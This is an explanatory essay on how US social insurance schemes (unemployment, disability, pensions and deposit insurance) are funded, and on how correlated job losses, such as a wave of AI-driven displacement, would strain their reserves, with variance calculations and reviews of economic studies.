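# Social insurance and correlated job losses from AI

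## Four insurance schemes and how each is paid for

Social insurance is government-provided insurance against individual misfortunes, such as losing a job, becoming too ill to work or outliving one's savings. *Social Insurance* (Chetty and Finkelstein, 2012) reports that in the United States it grew from less than 10 percent of the federal budget in the early 1950s to almost 60 percent by the time of their survey. An unemployment scheme is based on the expectation that in any year some people will lose their jobs while most keep theirs. What happens to such a scheme when very many people lose their jobs together, as they might if AI systems took over a large share of paid work within a few years?

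The strain could reach beyond unemployment insurance. Disability insurance and state pensions also get most of their income from wages. People without wages fall behind on their loans, which can hurt banks and the body that insures their deposits. Economists do not usually class deposit insurance as social insurance, but it has the same components as the other schemes.

### Paying in, saving up and covering a shortfall

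These schemes raise money through contributions or premiums. A contribution is a payment required by law, usually a share of wages. The income on which a scheme charges contributions is its contribution base. A roofer and a librarian on the same salary owe the same Social Security tax, even though the roofer is more likely to become disabled. A premium is the price of coverage, and insurers often charge riskier customers more, as the American deposit insurer does with banks that hold risky loans.

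A reserve is money that a scheme saves in good years to pay claims in bad ones, such as the balances that American states build up in their unemployment funds between recessions. A pay-as-you-go scheme instead pays today's benefits from today's contributions. For example, the tax on a cashier's wages this month helps pay a retired cashier's pension next month. Many schemes mix the two. A backstop is whoever must pay once the reserve is gone, usually the national treasury. When a state's unemployment fund is empty, for example, the federal government lends it the money for benefits.

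Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency of insured people or firms to take less care to avoid or shorten a loss. For example, a claimant with sixteen weeks of benefit left may turn down a dull job that she would otherwise have taken. Chetty and Finkelstein treat the design of benefits as a trade-off between limiting moral hazard and protecting claimants. Several rules that seem ungenerous, such as paying only half the old wage and requiring proof of job search, help limit moral hazard.

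Adverse selection occurs when the people at highest risk are the keenest to buy cover, such as workers who have heard that their plant is closing. It can empty a voluntary market. Suppose that three workers expect to lose an average of $200, $600 and $1,000 a year to unemployment, and that each would pay up to $150 more than their expected loss for cover. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge them all the same price. If all three bought, $600 each would cover its costs, but the safest worker will pay at most $350 and stays out. The other two cost $800 on average, which is more than the $750 the middle worker will pay, so she leaves too. The insurer ends up covering only the riskiest worker, at $1,000, even though all three would have paid what their own cover cost.

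In the textbook case that Chetty and Finkelstein describe, requiring everyone to join removes this loss. They warn that this does not always hold. Once administrative costs are counted, some people are not worth insuring, and a free market may sell too much insurance when people differ in their taste for it as well as in their risk. Even so, adverse selection remains a standard economic argument for compulsory insurance, and American workers and employers ordinarily cannot opt out of the unemployment, disability or state pension schemes.

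### Unemployment insurance

The Social Security Act of 1935 set up American unemployment insurance as a joint federal-state system, which now has 53 separate programmes. Employers pay for nearly all of it. The federal tax is 0.6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or at most $42, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). This tax covers administration, loans to states that run out of money and half the cost of extended benefits. Separate state taxes fund regular benefits. They raised an estimated $43.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with $7.2 billion from the federal tax, according to the same agency's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). Federal law also requires "experience rating", which means that a firm's state tax rate rises, up to a ceiling, with the amount of benefit its former employees have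 drawn. This guards against moral hazard among employers, who would otherwise have less reason to avoid layoffs.

Alaska is one example, though it is unusual in taxing workers as well as employers. In 2026 the state taxes the first $54,200 of pay (Weller, 2026, *Updating the jobless benefits system*). On a job that pays at least that much, an employer at the average rate of 1 percent owes $542 and the worker owes $271, most of which goes to training programmes. The state sets its rates to keep a reserve of 3 to 3.3 percent of all the wages the system covers, a range based on the cost of past downturns.

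To claim, a worker must have lost her job through no fault of her own, have earned enough in covered work over a 12-month period, and be able to work, available and looking. The largest group these rules generally exclude is the self-employed. The replacement rate, or the benefit as a share of the lost wage, is one half in most states. Benefits are capped at a weekly maximum, which in July 2025 ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts.

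Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, sixteen pay for fewer weeks and one pays for more. A further 13 or 20 weeks of Extended Benefits depend on a trigger, a rule that changes benefits or contributions automatically when a statistic crosses a set level. The trigger that applies in every state uses the insured unemployment rate, roughly the share of covered workers who are claiming regular benefits. Over 13 weeks, that rate must be at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years.

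Because that second condition measures change, a state that relies on this trigger alone will eventually fail the test if unemployment rises and then stays high. Payments then stop at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks. States may adopt other triggers, including one that requires a rate of 6 percent regardless of earlier years. The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of July 2026, no state had paid Extended Benefits for any period of unemployment after April 9, 2022.

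Federal law does not set how much a state must save for unemployment benefits. The states together held $75.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026). That is about twice what they paid in regular benefits in the 2025 fiscal year. A state whose fund runs out must still pay its claimants, and it can borrow from the federal government to do so. The loan usually carries interest if the state has not repaid it by the end of the fiscal year. To recover a loan still unpaid after roughly two years, the federal government raises its payroll tax on that state's employers by 0.3 percentage points, and by another 0.3 points for each further year of debt.

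In Denmark, workers choose whether to join an unemployment insurance fund. Members can draw benefits for up to two years, and general taxation covers much of the cost.

### Disability insurance

Social Security, the federal programme best known for old-age pensions, also insures workers against disability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* (2026), the payroll tax for the whole programme is 12.4 percent of earnings up to $184,500 in 2026. Workers and employers each pay half. The disability fund receives 1.8 points of the 12.4, and the retirement fund receives the other 10.6. In 2025, about 162 million workers had enough of a work record to qualify if they became disabled.

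The insured event is medical. A claimant must have an impairment that will probably end in death or last at least 12 months, and it must keep her from "substantial gainful activity", which for most people in 2026 means earning more than $1,690 a month. Officials consider her age, education and experience when they judge what work she could still do. A shortage of jobs does not qualify her under the rules, because the work she could do only has to exist in significant numbers somewhere in the national economy, even if there is none near her home and no employer has a vacancy.

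Benefits start after five full months and averaged $1,633 a month for disabled workers in January 2026. They continue until the worker dies, recovers, returns to substantial work or reaches full retirement age, which is 65 to 67 depending on year of birth. Most people who leave the rolls do so by reaching that age, so a claim that begins at 50 can easily last fifteen years. A disability award is therefore a much larger commitment than an unemployment claim, which lasted 15.4 weeks on average in fiscal year 2025.

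The disability fund held $223 billion at the end of 2025, more than a year's spending. The Treasury does not guarantee the fund. When it has run low, Congress has let it borrow from the retirement fund or has temporarily given it a larger share of the payroll tax, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report*.

In the Netherlands, employers bear much of the early cost, because they must generally keep paying a sick worker at least 70 percent of wages for up to two years before the public scheme takes over. The Dutch scheme, unlike the American one, also covers partial disability.

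### Pensions from the state and from employers

The American state pension is mainly pay-as-you-go. A worker with about ten years of covered employment can claim it from age 62, at a reduced rate, and receives it for life. Payroll taxes supplied 91.3 percent of the combined income of the retirement and disability funds in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). From 1983 to 2009 the programme took in more tax than it needed, and the surplus built a reserve that it is now spending. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) shows that the two funds received $1,449 billion and spent $1,609 billion in 2025, reducing their combined reserve to $2,561 billion. The disability fund holds $223 billion of that reserve, and the retirement fund holds the rest.

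That reserve consists of special Treasury securities. When the programme redeems them, the government must raise the cash through taxes or new borrowing, so the treasury is already involved while the reserve lasts. Once the reserve is gone, the programme can pay out only what it takes in. The trustees project that the retirement fund will exhaust its reserve in late 2032, and they attribute the shortfall mostly to demography.

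Employer pensions are usually funded, so money goes into investments during a worker's career and those investments pay for retirement. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises an income that typically depends on salary and years of service, and must make up any shortfall in the investments. In a defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), the worker owns an account and lives in retirement on whatever it holds, with no promised income for insurance to cover.

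If a private employer goes bankrupt and leaves too little money in its defined-benefit pension plan, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal body that Congress created in 1974, takes over the plan and pays pensions for life, up to a legal maximum. Its guarantee of single-employer plans depends on premiums from employers, who pay more if their plans are underfunded, and on the assets of the plans it takes over. The United States government is not liable for the corporation's debts, and the corporation can borrow at most $100 million from the Treasury.

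Australia reverses the American balance between the two kinds of pension. It funds its state pension from general taxation and pays it only to people whose income and assets fall below set limits, while employers must pay 12 percent of wages into workers' own investment accounts.

### Deposit insurance

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) gives each depositor a single payment or moves the account to another bank, usually within days. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* explains that the FDIC receives no money from the federal budget and is funded by charges to its member banks. The FDIC calls these charges assessments, but they are insurance premiums. Coverage is limited to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership. *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance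 bill* (Mueller, March 2026) describes a Senate proposal to let the FDIC raise that limit to as much as $5 million for some accounts.

Deposit insurance creates moral hazard because depositors whose money is safe in any case have little reason to ask what their bank does with it, which leaves the bank freer to take risks. The FDIC sees premiums that rise with risk as one remedy. It also defends collecting premiums in advance, arguing that charging banks after a failure risks costly delays and can weaken confidence in the whole system.

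The fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, or 1.42 percent of insured deposits (Gentry, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*). By mid-2026 the ratio had reached 1.48 percent (FDIC, 2026). The law requires a target of at least 1.35 percent, but the FDIC aims for 2 percent, which the fund has never reached. *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (Felton, 2025) explains that 2 percent is the lowest ratio that would have kept the fund above zero since 1950 without raising premiums during a crisis, when banks can least afford them.

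A Treasury credit line of up to $100 billion backs the fund, under the U.S. Code's *Borrowing authority* (2019) section. Felton describes it as a source of money for unforeseen losses, not losses the FDIC expects. Borrowing supplies cash quickly but does not rebuild the fund.

Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme recovers most of the cost of bank failures afterwards, through levies on surviving firms, rather than keeping a large standing fund.

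### Ordinary losses and emergency laws

| American scheme | Who pays in | What starts payment | How long it lasts | Reserve, end of 2025 | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employers; workers too in a few states | Loss of a job through no fault of the worker | Up to 26 weeks in most states | $75.3 billion | Federal loans to states |
| Disability insurance | Workers and employers | Impairment that prevents substantial work for a year or more | Until recovery, return to work, retirement age or death | $223 billion | None without a new law |
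| State pension | Workers and employers | Claim at 62 or later | Life | About $2,338 billion | None without a new law |
| Defined-benefit employer pension | Mainly employers | Retirement | Usually life | Each plan's own investments | Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, up to a maximum |
| Deposit insurance | Banks | Failure of a bank | One payment | $153.9 billion | Treasury credit line of $100 billion |

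Unemployment insurance ordinarily covers some months without work for a person with a recent wage, plus a few more where a state's unemployment has jumped. Congress has provided longer help in national recessions, creating temporary benefits nine times between 1958 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ordinary loss for disability insurance is a steady flow of new impairments that actuaries can forecast, and for the state pension it is the ageing of the population. If either fund runs out, Congress has to choose between higher taxes, lower benefits and money from elsewhere. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation can absorb the failure of individual companies, but Congress would also have to deal with a wave of failures too large for the corporation to cover. The FDIC bases its target on the worst periods on record, so it saves even for a banking crisis. It would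 need a new law only if losses exceeded the fund, higher premiums and the credit line combined.

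## Independent losses, correlated losses and who can carry them

The manager of an unemployment fund needs a good estimate of how many workers will lose their jobs next year, but not which ones, because the number determines most of the fund's costs. Losses are independent when knowing that one person has suffered a loss does not help predict whether another will. The estimate is easy to make for a large pool with independent losses. Losses are correlated when they tend to strike many members of a pool at the same time. The usual cause is a common shock, an event such as a recession or a new technology that raises the risk of loss for many people at once. Even a very weak correlation can make losses in a large pool hard to forecast.

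### The variance of a pool

Suppose a pool has n workers, each with the same chance p of losing her job during the year. Each worker counts as 1 if she loses her job and 0 if she keeps it, so the share of the pool that loses a job is the sum of these values divided by n. That share equals p on average, and its standard deviation, the square root of its variance, measures how far it typically is from p.

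One worker's score has variance p(1 − p). Two workers' scores also have a covariance, which measures how far they move together and equals r × p(1 − p). Here r is the correlation between the two workers. It is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always lose or keep their jobs together. The variance of a sum is the total of all the individual variances and all the covariances. A pool of n workers has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions, so the sum of the scores has variance p(1 − p)[n + n(n − 1)r]. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², and the result is:

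Variance of the share = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

The factor p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about whether a single worker will lose her job. It is largest when her chance of losing it is one half, and zero when the loss is impossible or certain. The term 1/n shrinks as workers join, because one worker's bad luck offsets another's good luck. The term in r does not shrink, because (1 − 1/n) approaches 1 as n grows, so the whole bracket approaches r. Idiosyncratic risk is the part that a large pool averages away, and aggregate risk is the part that remains.

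Suppose that p is 5 percent. If r is 0.01, then learning that one worker has lost her job raises the chance that another has lost hers from 5 percent to 5.95 percent. Few people would notice a link that weak. Its effect on the standard deviation of the share, in percentage points, is as follows:

| Workers in the pool | Independent losses (r = 0) | Correlated losses (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 3.07 |
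| 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.18 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.002 | 2.18 |

In the pool of a million workers, a correlation of r = 0.01 makes the typical forecasting error a hundred times larger than it would be if losses were independent. The pool's loss rate is about as hard to forecast as that of 100 workers with independent losses. Adding members beyond 10,000 makes the rate almost no easier to forecast.

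If each claim costs $6,000, the pool of a million workers expects 50,000 claims and must charge each worker $300 to pay for them. Its managers might also want a reserve large enough for a year three standard deviations worse than average. If losses are independent, that reserve is about $4 million, or $4 a worker. If r is 0.01, it is about $392 million, or $392 a worker, which is more than a full year's contributions.

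Even that figure may be misleading, because r does not determine how bad the worst years are. A correlation of 0.01 could arise if half of all years had a loss rate of 2.8 percent and the other half 7.2 percent. It could also arise if nine years in ten had a rate of 4.3 percent and the tenth had 11.5 percent, or if one year in a hundred had 27 percent and the rest had 4.8 percent. A reserve of $392 million would be more than enough in the first case and just enough in the second. In the last case, it would cover less than a third of the extra claims.

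### Cases that look like correlation

When a factory closes, everyone in it loses a job on the same day, so losses within the factory are perfectly correlated. In a large pool the effect is still modest. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every job loss among a million workers came from the closure of a plant with 500 employees, and that each plant closed or survived independently. The standard deviation would be about 0.49 points, far above the 0.02 for independent workers. In a pool of 100 million workers in such plants, it would fall to 0.05. Clustered losses therefore call for a wider pool. A town could not insure itself against the closure of its main employer, but a state might, and a country could easily.

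Population ageing affects nearly every member of a pension scheme, but most of it involves no correlation in the formula's sense, because variance measures departures from what is expected and most ageing is expected. Priest (1996) points out in *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* that nobody can insure against a loss that is certain to occur in a particular period. People can only save for it beforehand or move their savings around afterwards. Social Security's trustees can name the year in which they expect the retirement fund to run out, so a scheme can evidently head for a shortfall without any common shock. A medical advance that unexpectedly added five years to most lives would be a common shock.

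Recessions affect many workers at once and are hard to predict. Fund managers expect another one eventually but don't know in which year it will start or how deep it will be, so they cannot simply add its cost to next year's contribution.

If the average risk, p, rises from 5 to 8 percent and everyone knows it, the contribution in the example must rise from $300 to $480. But if losses remain independent, the standard deviation of the share of workers who lose their jobs stays below 0.03 percentage points, and the pool needs hardly any reserve. If instead nobody knows p, and next year's rate is equally likely to be 5 or 8 percent, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points however many workers join, because they all face the same unknown rate. A new technology could therefore create an aggregate risk for a fund while its effect on employment is uncertain, and later only a high but predictable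 cost.

### Why companies hardly sell unemployment insurance

Companies sell insurance against death, fire and disability, but very little against losing a job. One possible explanation is that job losses are correlated. An insurer would have to hold a large reserve for the bad years and pay its investors a return on it, and new capital would be hardest to raise when claims were highest. The main alternative explanation is adverse selection, meaning that cover appeals most to workers who expect to lose their jobs.

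*Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) tests the second explanation with a long-running American survey of people over 50. Interviewers asked employed people for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months, and a later round of interviews established who had. The sample contains 26,640 answers from 1992 to 2013. The average answer was 15.7 percent, but only 3.1 percent lost a job involuntarily. The answers still contained information that an insurer could not have obtained from an application form. Among people of similar age, occupation, industry, wage and length of service, those whose answer was 10 points higher were, on average, 0.8 percentage points more likely to lose their job.

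Households also acted on what they knew. Spouses of workers who put their chance of losing their job above 50 percent were about 2 percentage points more likely to start work than spouses of workers who put it at zero, compared with an average rate of 3.9 percent. In a second survey, families' spending on food fell by 2.7 percent between two years and one year before the worker became unemployed. People who make such changes would presumably also buy insurance if someone offered it.

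Any price low enough to attract a worker with a 2 percent chance of losing her job will also attract everyone at higher risk. If the average risk in that group is 8 percent, the price must be roughly four times what her own risk would justify to cover the group's claims. Hendren calls this multiple the pooled price ratio. A market can exist only if some workers are willing to pay it.

Hendren estimated that workers would not pay enough for private unemployment insurance to cover the markup an insurer would need. Judging by how far food spending falls when people become unemployed, workers would pay 16 to 26 percent more than the cost of their own expected claims. The steps they take before losing a job suggest a higher figure, around 60 percent. An insurer that did not know how risks were distributed would need a markup of at least 77 percent. One that knew the distribution and aimed its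 policy at the most favourable group would need about 336 percent. The 77 percent figure rests on weak assumptions, while the 336 percent figure requires stronger ones about the errors in people's survey answers.

The usual remedies did little. A six-month waiting period lowered the minimum markup only to 58 percent. Selling only to people with more than five years in the job raised it to 110 percent, because the few who knew they were in danger then differed more from the rest of the group, who were very safe. The government scheme doesn't seem to be crowding out a private one either. Hendren extrapolates from earlier work that abolishing it might triple what workers would pay for cover, but they still wouldn't pay the markup required.

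This argument has two weaknesses. First, the floor of 77 percent is not far above the more generous estimates of what people would pay, and some of those exceed 90 percent, so the firm conclusion that no market could survive depends mainly on the 336 percent figure. Second, workers may overestimate their risk of losing their jobs. Hendren calculates that a market could work if people believed job loss to be 5.7 times as likely as it is, and dismisses this as a very large bias, yet the average answer in the survey was five times the true rate. Hendren replies that errors in answers about rare events push the average up, which is reasonable but leaves some doubt about what workers believe.

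There has been little experience with private unemployment insurance. A company called PayCheck Guardian began selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Industry consultants blamed customers who knew their own situation better than the insurer did. The timing is equally consistent with correlated losses, since the company was selling during a severe recession. Hendren roughly estimates that a later product, IncomeAssure, charged more than 500 percent above the fair price.

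Hendren also tested the correlation explanation. Differences between years account for only 0.19 percent of the variation in whether a worker loses her job, and they would account for much more if job losses were mainly a common shock. An insurer that feared recessions could tie its contracts to the national unemployment rate and insure the remaining 99.81 percent. But Hendren estimates, after allowing for differences between years, that adverse selection is severe enough to destroy the market for that remainder too.

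This is a persuasive account of why the market is missing. But the common part of the risk can still be large for whoever runs the pool, even though it barely matters to an individual worker. If the year is the only thing that links one worker's loss to another's, then 0.0019 is also the correlation r in the variance formula. For a large pool with a loss rate of 3.1 percent, that gives a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, or nearly a quarter of the average bill. In a pool of a million, more than 99.9 percent of the variance comes from the common part, because pooling removes almost everything else. The 0.0019 figure is rough, since it comes from older workers and a handful of survey years that end before the pandemic.

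To protect the insurer from recessions, the contract tied to the unemployment rate would have to pay less, or cost more, when unemployment was high. Workers would then bear the aggregate risk themselves, unless the insurer found investors willing to take it.

An employer often knows as much as the worker about which jobs are at risk, which could give it an advantage over an outside insurer. Hendren suggests several reasons why firms still do not offer more severance pay. One is that job losses within a single firm are correlated and come when the firm is short of money.

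### What a state can do that a company cannot

Compulsory membership deals with adverse selection but not correlation, because the term in r remains even when the pool contains everyone. To carry aggregate risk, a state has to bring money into the pool from other years or other uses. It has one general advantage in doing this. *Public Insurance Provision and Non-Market Failures* (Leonard and Zeckhauser, 1983) cites the common observation that only the government can collect its premiums after the loss has happened. A company that billed its customers after a bad year would lose them.

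The most famous argument for having the state bear risk is Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's 1970 theorem about public investment. Suppose a project has an uncertain result with variance V, and the government divides the result equally among N taxpayers. Each share has variance V/N². The amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is roughly proportional to its variance, so the cost of bearing the risk is proportional to V/N² for each taxpayer and to V/N for all of them together. The total becomes negligible when there are enough taxpayers. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result comes from distributing each risk among many people, not from the government's ability to pool many investments. The theorem could therefore apply to a single large loss.

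The theorem is hard to apply to unemployment because it requires the project's result to be independent of what taxpayers otherwise earn. If the bill arrives when their incomes are already down, each person's cost has an extra part that shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, so its total over N taxpayers does not shrink at all. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) identifies another demanding condition: the project must have no effect on tax revenue. It gives the example of an irrigation scheme, which raises farmers' incomes and so the tax they pay. Mass unemployment lowers revenue, because people who lose their wages stop paying tax on them. The theorem gives good support for a national scheme that helps one county after its largest employer closes, but much less for one facing a national recession, when most of the people who would share the cost are worse off themselves.

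Roger Gordon and Hal Varian extended the argument to risk sharing between generations in 1988. Two people can agree to share a risk only if both are alive before they know how it turns out. A worker who loses her job this year could not have made such an agreement with people not yet born, but a government can achieve much the same result by borrowing to pay her benefits and taxing the later generation to repay the debt. An insurance company can borrow too, but its lenders must consider whether future customers will choose to buy its policies, whereas future taxpayers have to pay the tax.

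The variance formula gives a rough idea of the gain if n is the number of generations and r is the correlation between their fortunes. Four generations that shared independent shocks equally would each carry a quarter of the variance they would face alone. If r were 0.5, each would carry five-eighths. In practice, borrowing only moves losses to later generations, so the sharing is never that even. It also requires later voters to honour a debt they had no part in. Borrowing works best for a temporary shock, because a lasting fall in employment would also hurt the later generations who were supposed to help pay for it, unless its cause had also made them richer in a form the government could tax.

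In *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role*, Shavell starts from assumptions less favorable to a role for the state. He supposes that private insurance works perfectly and that all n people in an economy can sign one contract to share their losses. If m of them each lose h, the best contract pays each victim (1 − m/n)h and leaves everyone, victim or not, (m/n)h poorer. When 5 percent of people lose $20,000 each, victims recover 95 percent of their loss and everyone is $1,000 worse off. When 40 percent lose the same amount, victims recover 60 percent and everyone is $8,000 worse off. If everyone suffers the loss, the contract pays nothing, because nobody is left to compensate the victims.

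In this model the government cannot spread the loss more widely, because the private contract already includes everyone. It can still help because it controls money outside the contract, which it spends on public goods such as parks and roads. Once losses are large enough, an extra dollar is worth more to people as private income than as public spending, so the government can raise welfare by cutting public spending and paying the victims. Part of this relief displaces private payments, so a victim who receives a grant g ends up better off by only (m/n)g. Cutting taxes in bad years would have the same effect as paying relief.

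The argument holds only if the government provides public goods and can cut spending on them at short notice. Without public goods, Shavell notes, the government could offer nothing that private contracts did not. He also leaves moral hazard out of the model and treats the size of each loss as given. That last assumption suits a flood better than a recession, because cutting public spending in a recession may put more people out of work. Shavell has disasters in mind, and remarks that government involvement in disability and health insurance seems to have a different basis.

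### Priest's objection

Priest argues that governments are worse than companies at insuring catastrophes. In his account, insurance reduces risk by combining independent losses, charging risky customers more, and limiting moral hazard through deductibles and exclusions. A government has to include everyone, so it takes on correlated losses that a company would decline. It is also reluctant to charge people different prices, and voters press it to be generous. According to Priest, this leaves the government only transferring money to people who have already suffered a loss. He writes that such redistribution "is not insurance", because it does not reduce the total loss.

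Priest's evidence comes from two government studies of aid to American farmers. After the Mississippi floods of 1993, one Missouri farmer received $200,000 in disaster aid for a property he had bought for $138,000 three weeks before the flooding. Three counties that had reported no turnip greens before the programme began received 45 percent of the national aid for lost turnip greens. Committees that included local farmers set the expected harvests from which officials calculated the payments. Priest concedes that many of the examples may be simple fraud, which private insurers suffer as well, but he thinks the pattern reflects how governments work.

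Pooling can reduce the reserves needed even when losses are not independent. Priest writes that combining such losses is unproductive, because the insurer would need reserves as large as those its customers would have to keep on their own, but this is true only if r is close to 1. With r at 0.01, a worker alone would need $6,000 in savings to be sure of covering her claim, while the pool needs only a $300 contribution and a $392 reserve for each member. The correlation makes the pool a hundred times less predictable than it would be with independent losses, but pooling still removes nine-tenths of the standard deviation that a single worker faces.

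Priest expects private markets to do better once people stop relying on government help, but if Hendren is right, abolishing public unemployment insurance would leave most workers uninsured. Redistribution can also reduce an individual's risk. A worker who does not know whether she will lose her job is safer if she is legally entitled to a benefit, even though the entitlement does not reduce the number of layoffs.

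Priest's criticism is stronger for aid that isn't funded in advance. Regular American unemployment insurance has some of the controls he finds lacking, such as tax rates that rise with a firm's layoffs and benefits well below the worker's old wage. Emergency aid paid from general revenue has no premium. Leonard and Zeckhauser see an advantage in collecting money only after the damage is known, because the government saves the cost of collection in lucky years. But they warn that this makes it easy to accept a liability without asking how large it might be. For example, Congress charged no premium when it took on all liability above $600 million for any nuclear plant accident, which gave utilities one less reason to hesitate before building.

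A government that insures against a common shock in one scheme may also end up paying for that shock elsewhere. Leonard and Zeckhauser believe that the 1974 federal guarantee of private pensions contributed to the 1979 decision to guarantee the debts of the car maker Chrysler, whose failure would have brought down its pension fund.

### Did states assume that losses were independent?

The history of unemployment insurance suggests that correlated job losses were part of the reason for creating it, and that a new wave of them would not break its founding assumption. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, during the Great Depression, when few people could have thought of unemployment as a matter of separate personal misfortunes. A state has the clearest reason to take on a risk when private insurers and families cannot carry it, and correlation is one reason they cannot.

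Chetty and Finkelstein list the standard justifications for social insurance as market failure, redistribution and paternalism. Their survey concentrates on adverse selection, which would justify compulsory insurance even if every loss were independent. None of these justifications requires losses to be independent. Extended Benefits, federal loans to states and the temporary benefits added in national recessions all allow for correlated losses.

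The broad premise is therefore wrong, at least for unemployment insurance. A narrower premise is easier to defend, namely that legislators expected common shocks but designed several parts of the scheme for shocks of limited size that end fairly soon.

By the end of 2025, the American states had saved enough in their reserves to pay two years of regular benefits. If contributions held steady, those reserves could finance double the usual benefits for two years, or triple for one. This calculation overstates what the states could pay, because each has its own account and one state's savings cannot pay another's claims. A state that bases its reserve target on past downturns, as Alaska does, also assumes that the next one will resemble them.

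Experience rating of employers' contributions relies on a similar assumption, that a few firms lay off workers while the rest keep hiring. After a common shock, many firms' rates rise together, and employers in states with unpaid federal loans also face an extra federal tax. A higher rate brings in less revenue than expected if the contribution base has fallen.

The length of benefits may be the least visible case. Twenty-six weeks is a reasonable limit if most claimants find work within that time. When many people lose their jobs together, they compete for the same vacancies and stay unemployed longer. The variance formula includes only the number of claims, not their length, so it understates the risk to the fund. If the number of claims doubled and the average claim grew from the 15.4 weeks of fiscal year 2025 to 22 weeks, the cost would nearly triple. People still unemployed after 26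 weeks would then depend on Extended Benefits, whose trigger in some states fails when unemployment stays high, or on a new act of Congress.

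## Reserves: US unemployment insurance in two recessions

An unemployment fund has an adequate reserve if it can pay benefits through a recession without borrowing. Most American states had to borrow in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and more than two-fifths had to in 2020.

### How a state fund fills and empties

States tax employers on each worker's pay, but only up to a cap. Federal law requires the cap to be at least $7,000 a year and the state's highest tax rate to be at least 5.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a state that keeps the $7,000 minimum, an employer owes the same tax for an engineer earning $150,000 as for a part-time cook earning $7,000.

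Experience rating raises a firm's tax rate after layoffs, but it recovers the cost of benefits slowly. Suppose a state taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages, at a top rate of 5.4 percent, the lowest cap and top rate that federal law allows. A firm there with 100 workers pays 2 percent, or $140 a worker. It lays off ten people, who each draw the recent national average of $475 a week for 15.4 weeks, which costs the fund about $73,000. Even if the firm's rate rises immediately to 5.4 percent, its yearly tax on the 90 remaining workers rises by only about $21,000, so the fund takes more than three years to recover the money. A firm already at the top rate pays nothing extra for further layoffs, and other employers have to make up the difference.

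Taxes rise after a slump because tax rates respond to benefits already paid. Some states also raise rates automatically when their fund runs low. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* shows this delay. In fiscal 2020, which ended that September, states paid $125.3 billion in regular benefits and collected $36.9 billion. Collections peaked two years later at $59.3 billion, when benefits had fallen to $22.2 billion. Part of the increase in collections came from non-tax money that some states added to their funds in 2021 and 2022.

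The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that unemployment insurance should take money out of a strong economy and put it back into a weak one. Late tax rises suit that purpose after a short recession, but after a long one they take effect while many people are still looking for work.

If a state leaves a federal loan unpaid, its employers also face a surcharge on the federal payroll tax that grows each year. For 2025, California's employers owed a federal tax of 1.8 percent, or up to $126 a worker instead of $42, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California, Virgin Islands Get 2025 FUTA Credit Reduction* (2025). The surcharge does not depend on an employer's layoffs, so a bakery that has never dismissed anyone pays the same rate as a film studio that has just dismissed hundreds.

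From the fifth year of a state's debt, a second surcharge can apply if the state's tax rate is too low to cover its recent benefits. A federal waiver spared California's employers a further 3.7 percentage points for 2025, according to Spidell's *FUTA rate waiver approved, avoiding large increase* (2025). Without another waiver, the rate for 2026 could be 5.9 percent, or $413 a worker, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

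### Measuring an adequate reserve

A balance in dollars means little without knowing how large the state is and what a recession costs there. The department therefore uses the average high cost multiple, a measure that a federal advisory council recommended in the 1990s. It has two ingredients. The reserve ratio is the fund's balance divided by a year's total wages in covered jobs. The benefit cost rate is a year's benefits divided by that year's wages. Then:

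Average high cost multiple = reserve ratio ÷ average of the three highest benefit cost rates in the last 20 years

The period is longer than 20 years if needed to include three recessions. A fund with a multiple of 1 could pay a full year of benefits at the average rate of those three bad years, with no new income. The department treats 1 as the minimum for a state entering a recession. States that have reached it in the last five years, and have kept their taxes up since, can borrow without interest if they repay by the end of September.

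Ohio's fund held $1.91 billion on January 1, 2026, or 0.65 percent of the state's covered wages. In its three costliest years, benefits averaged 1.51 percent of wages. At that rate, the fund could pay benefits for 0.43 of a year, or about five months. Ohio last met the standard in 1974. Benefits in 2025 were only 0.34 percent of wages, and at that rate the fund could pay them for nearly two years.

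The multiple is limited because it measures readiness only against the worst years of roughly the last two decades. Nevada met the standard at the end of 2019 and still had to borrow $332 million. Its costliest year, presumably 2020, cost 4.16 percent of wages and now counts in the average, so Nevada's fund scores only 0.83 even though it holds 2.47 percent of wages, nearly four times Ohio's ratio. South Dakota scores 1.70 with 1.03 percent of wages because its past recessions cost little. If a new technology displaced workers whom earlier recessions had spared, a state like South Dakota could meet the standard and still run out of money.

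Even a fund that exactly meets the standard has only enough money for one year, while the costs of a deep recession can continue for several. The standard is also based on the average cost of three bad years, which is lower than the cost of the worst one.

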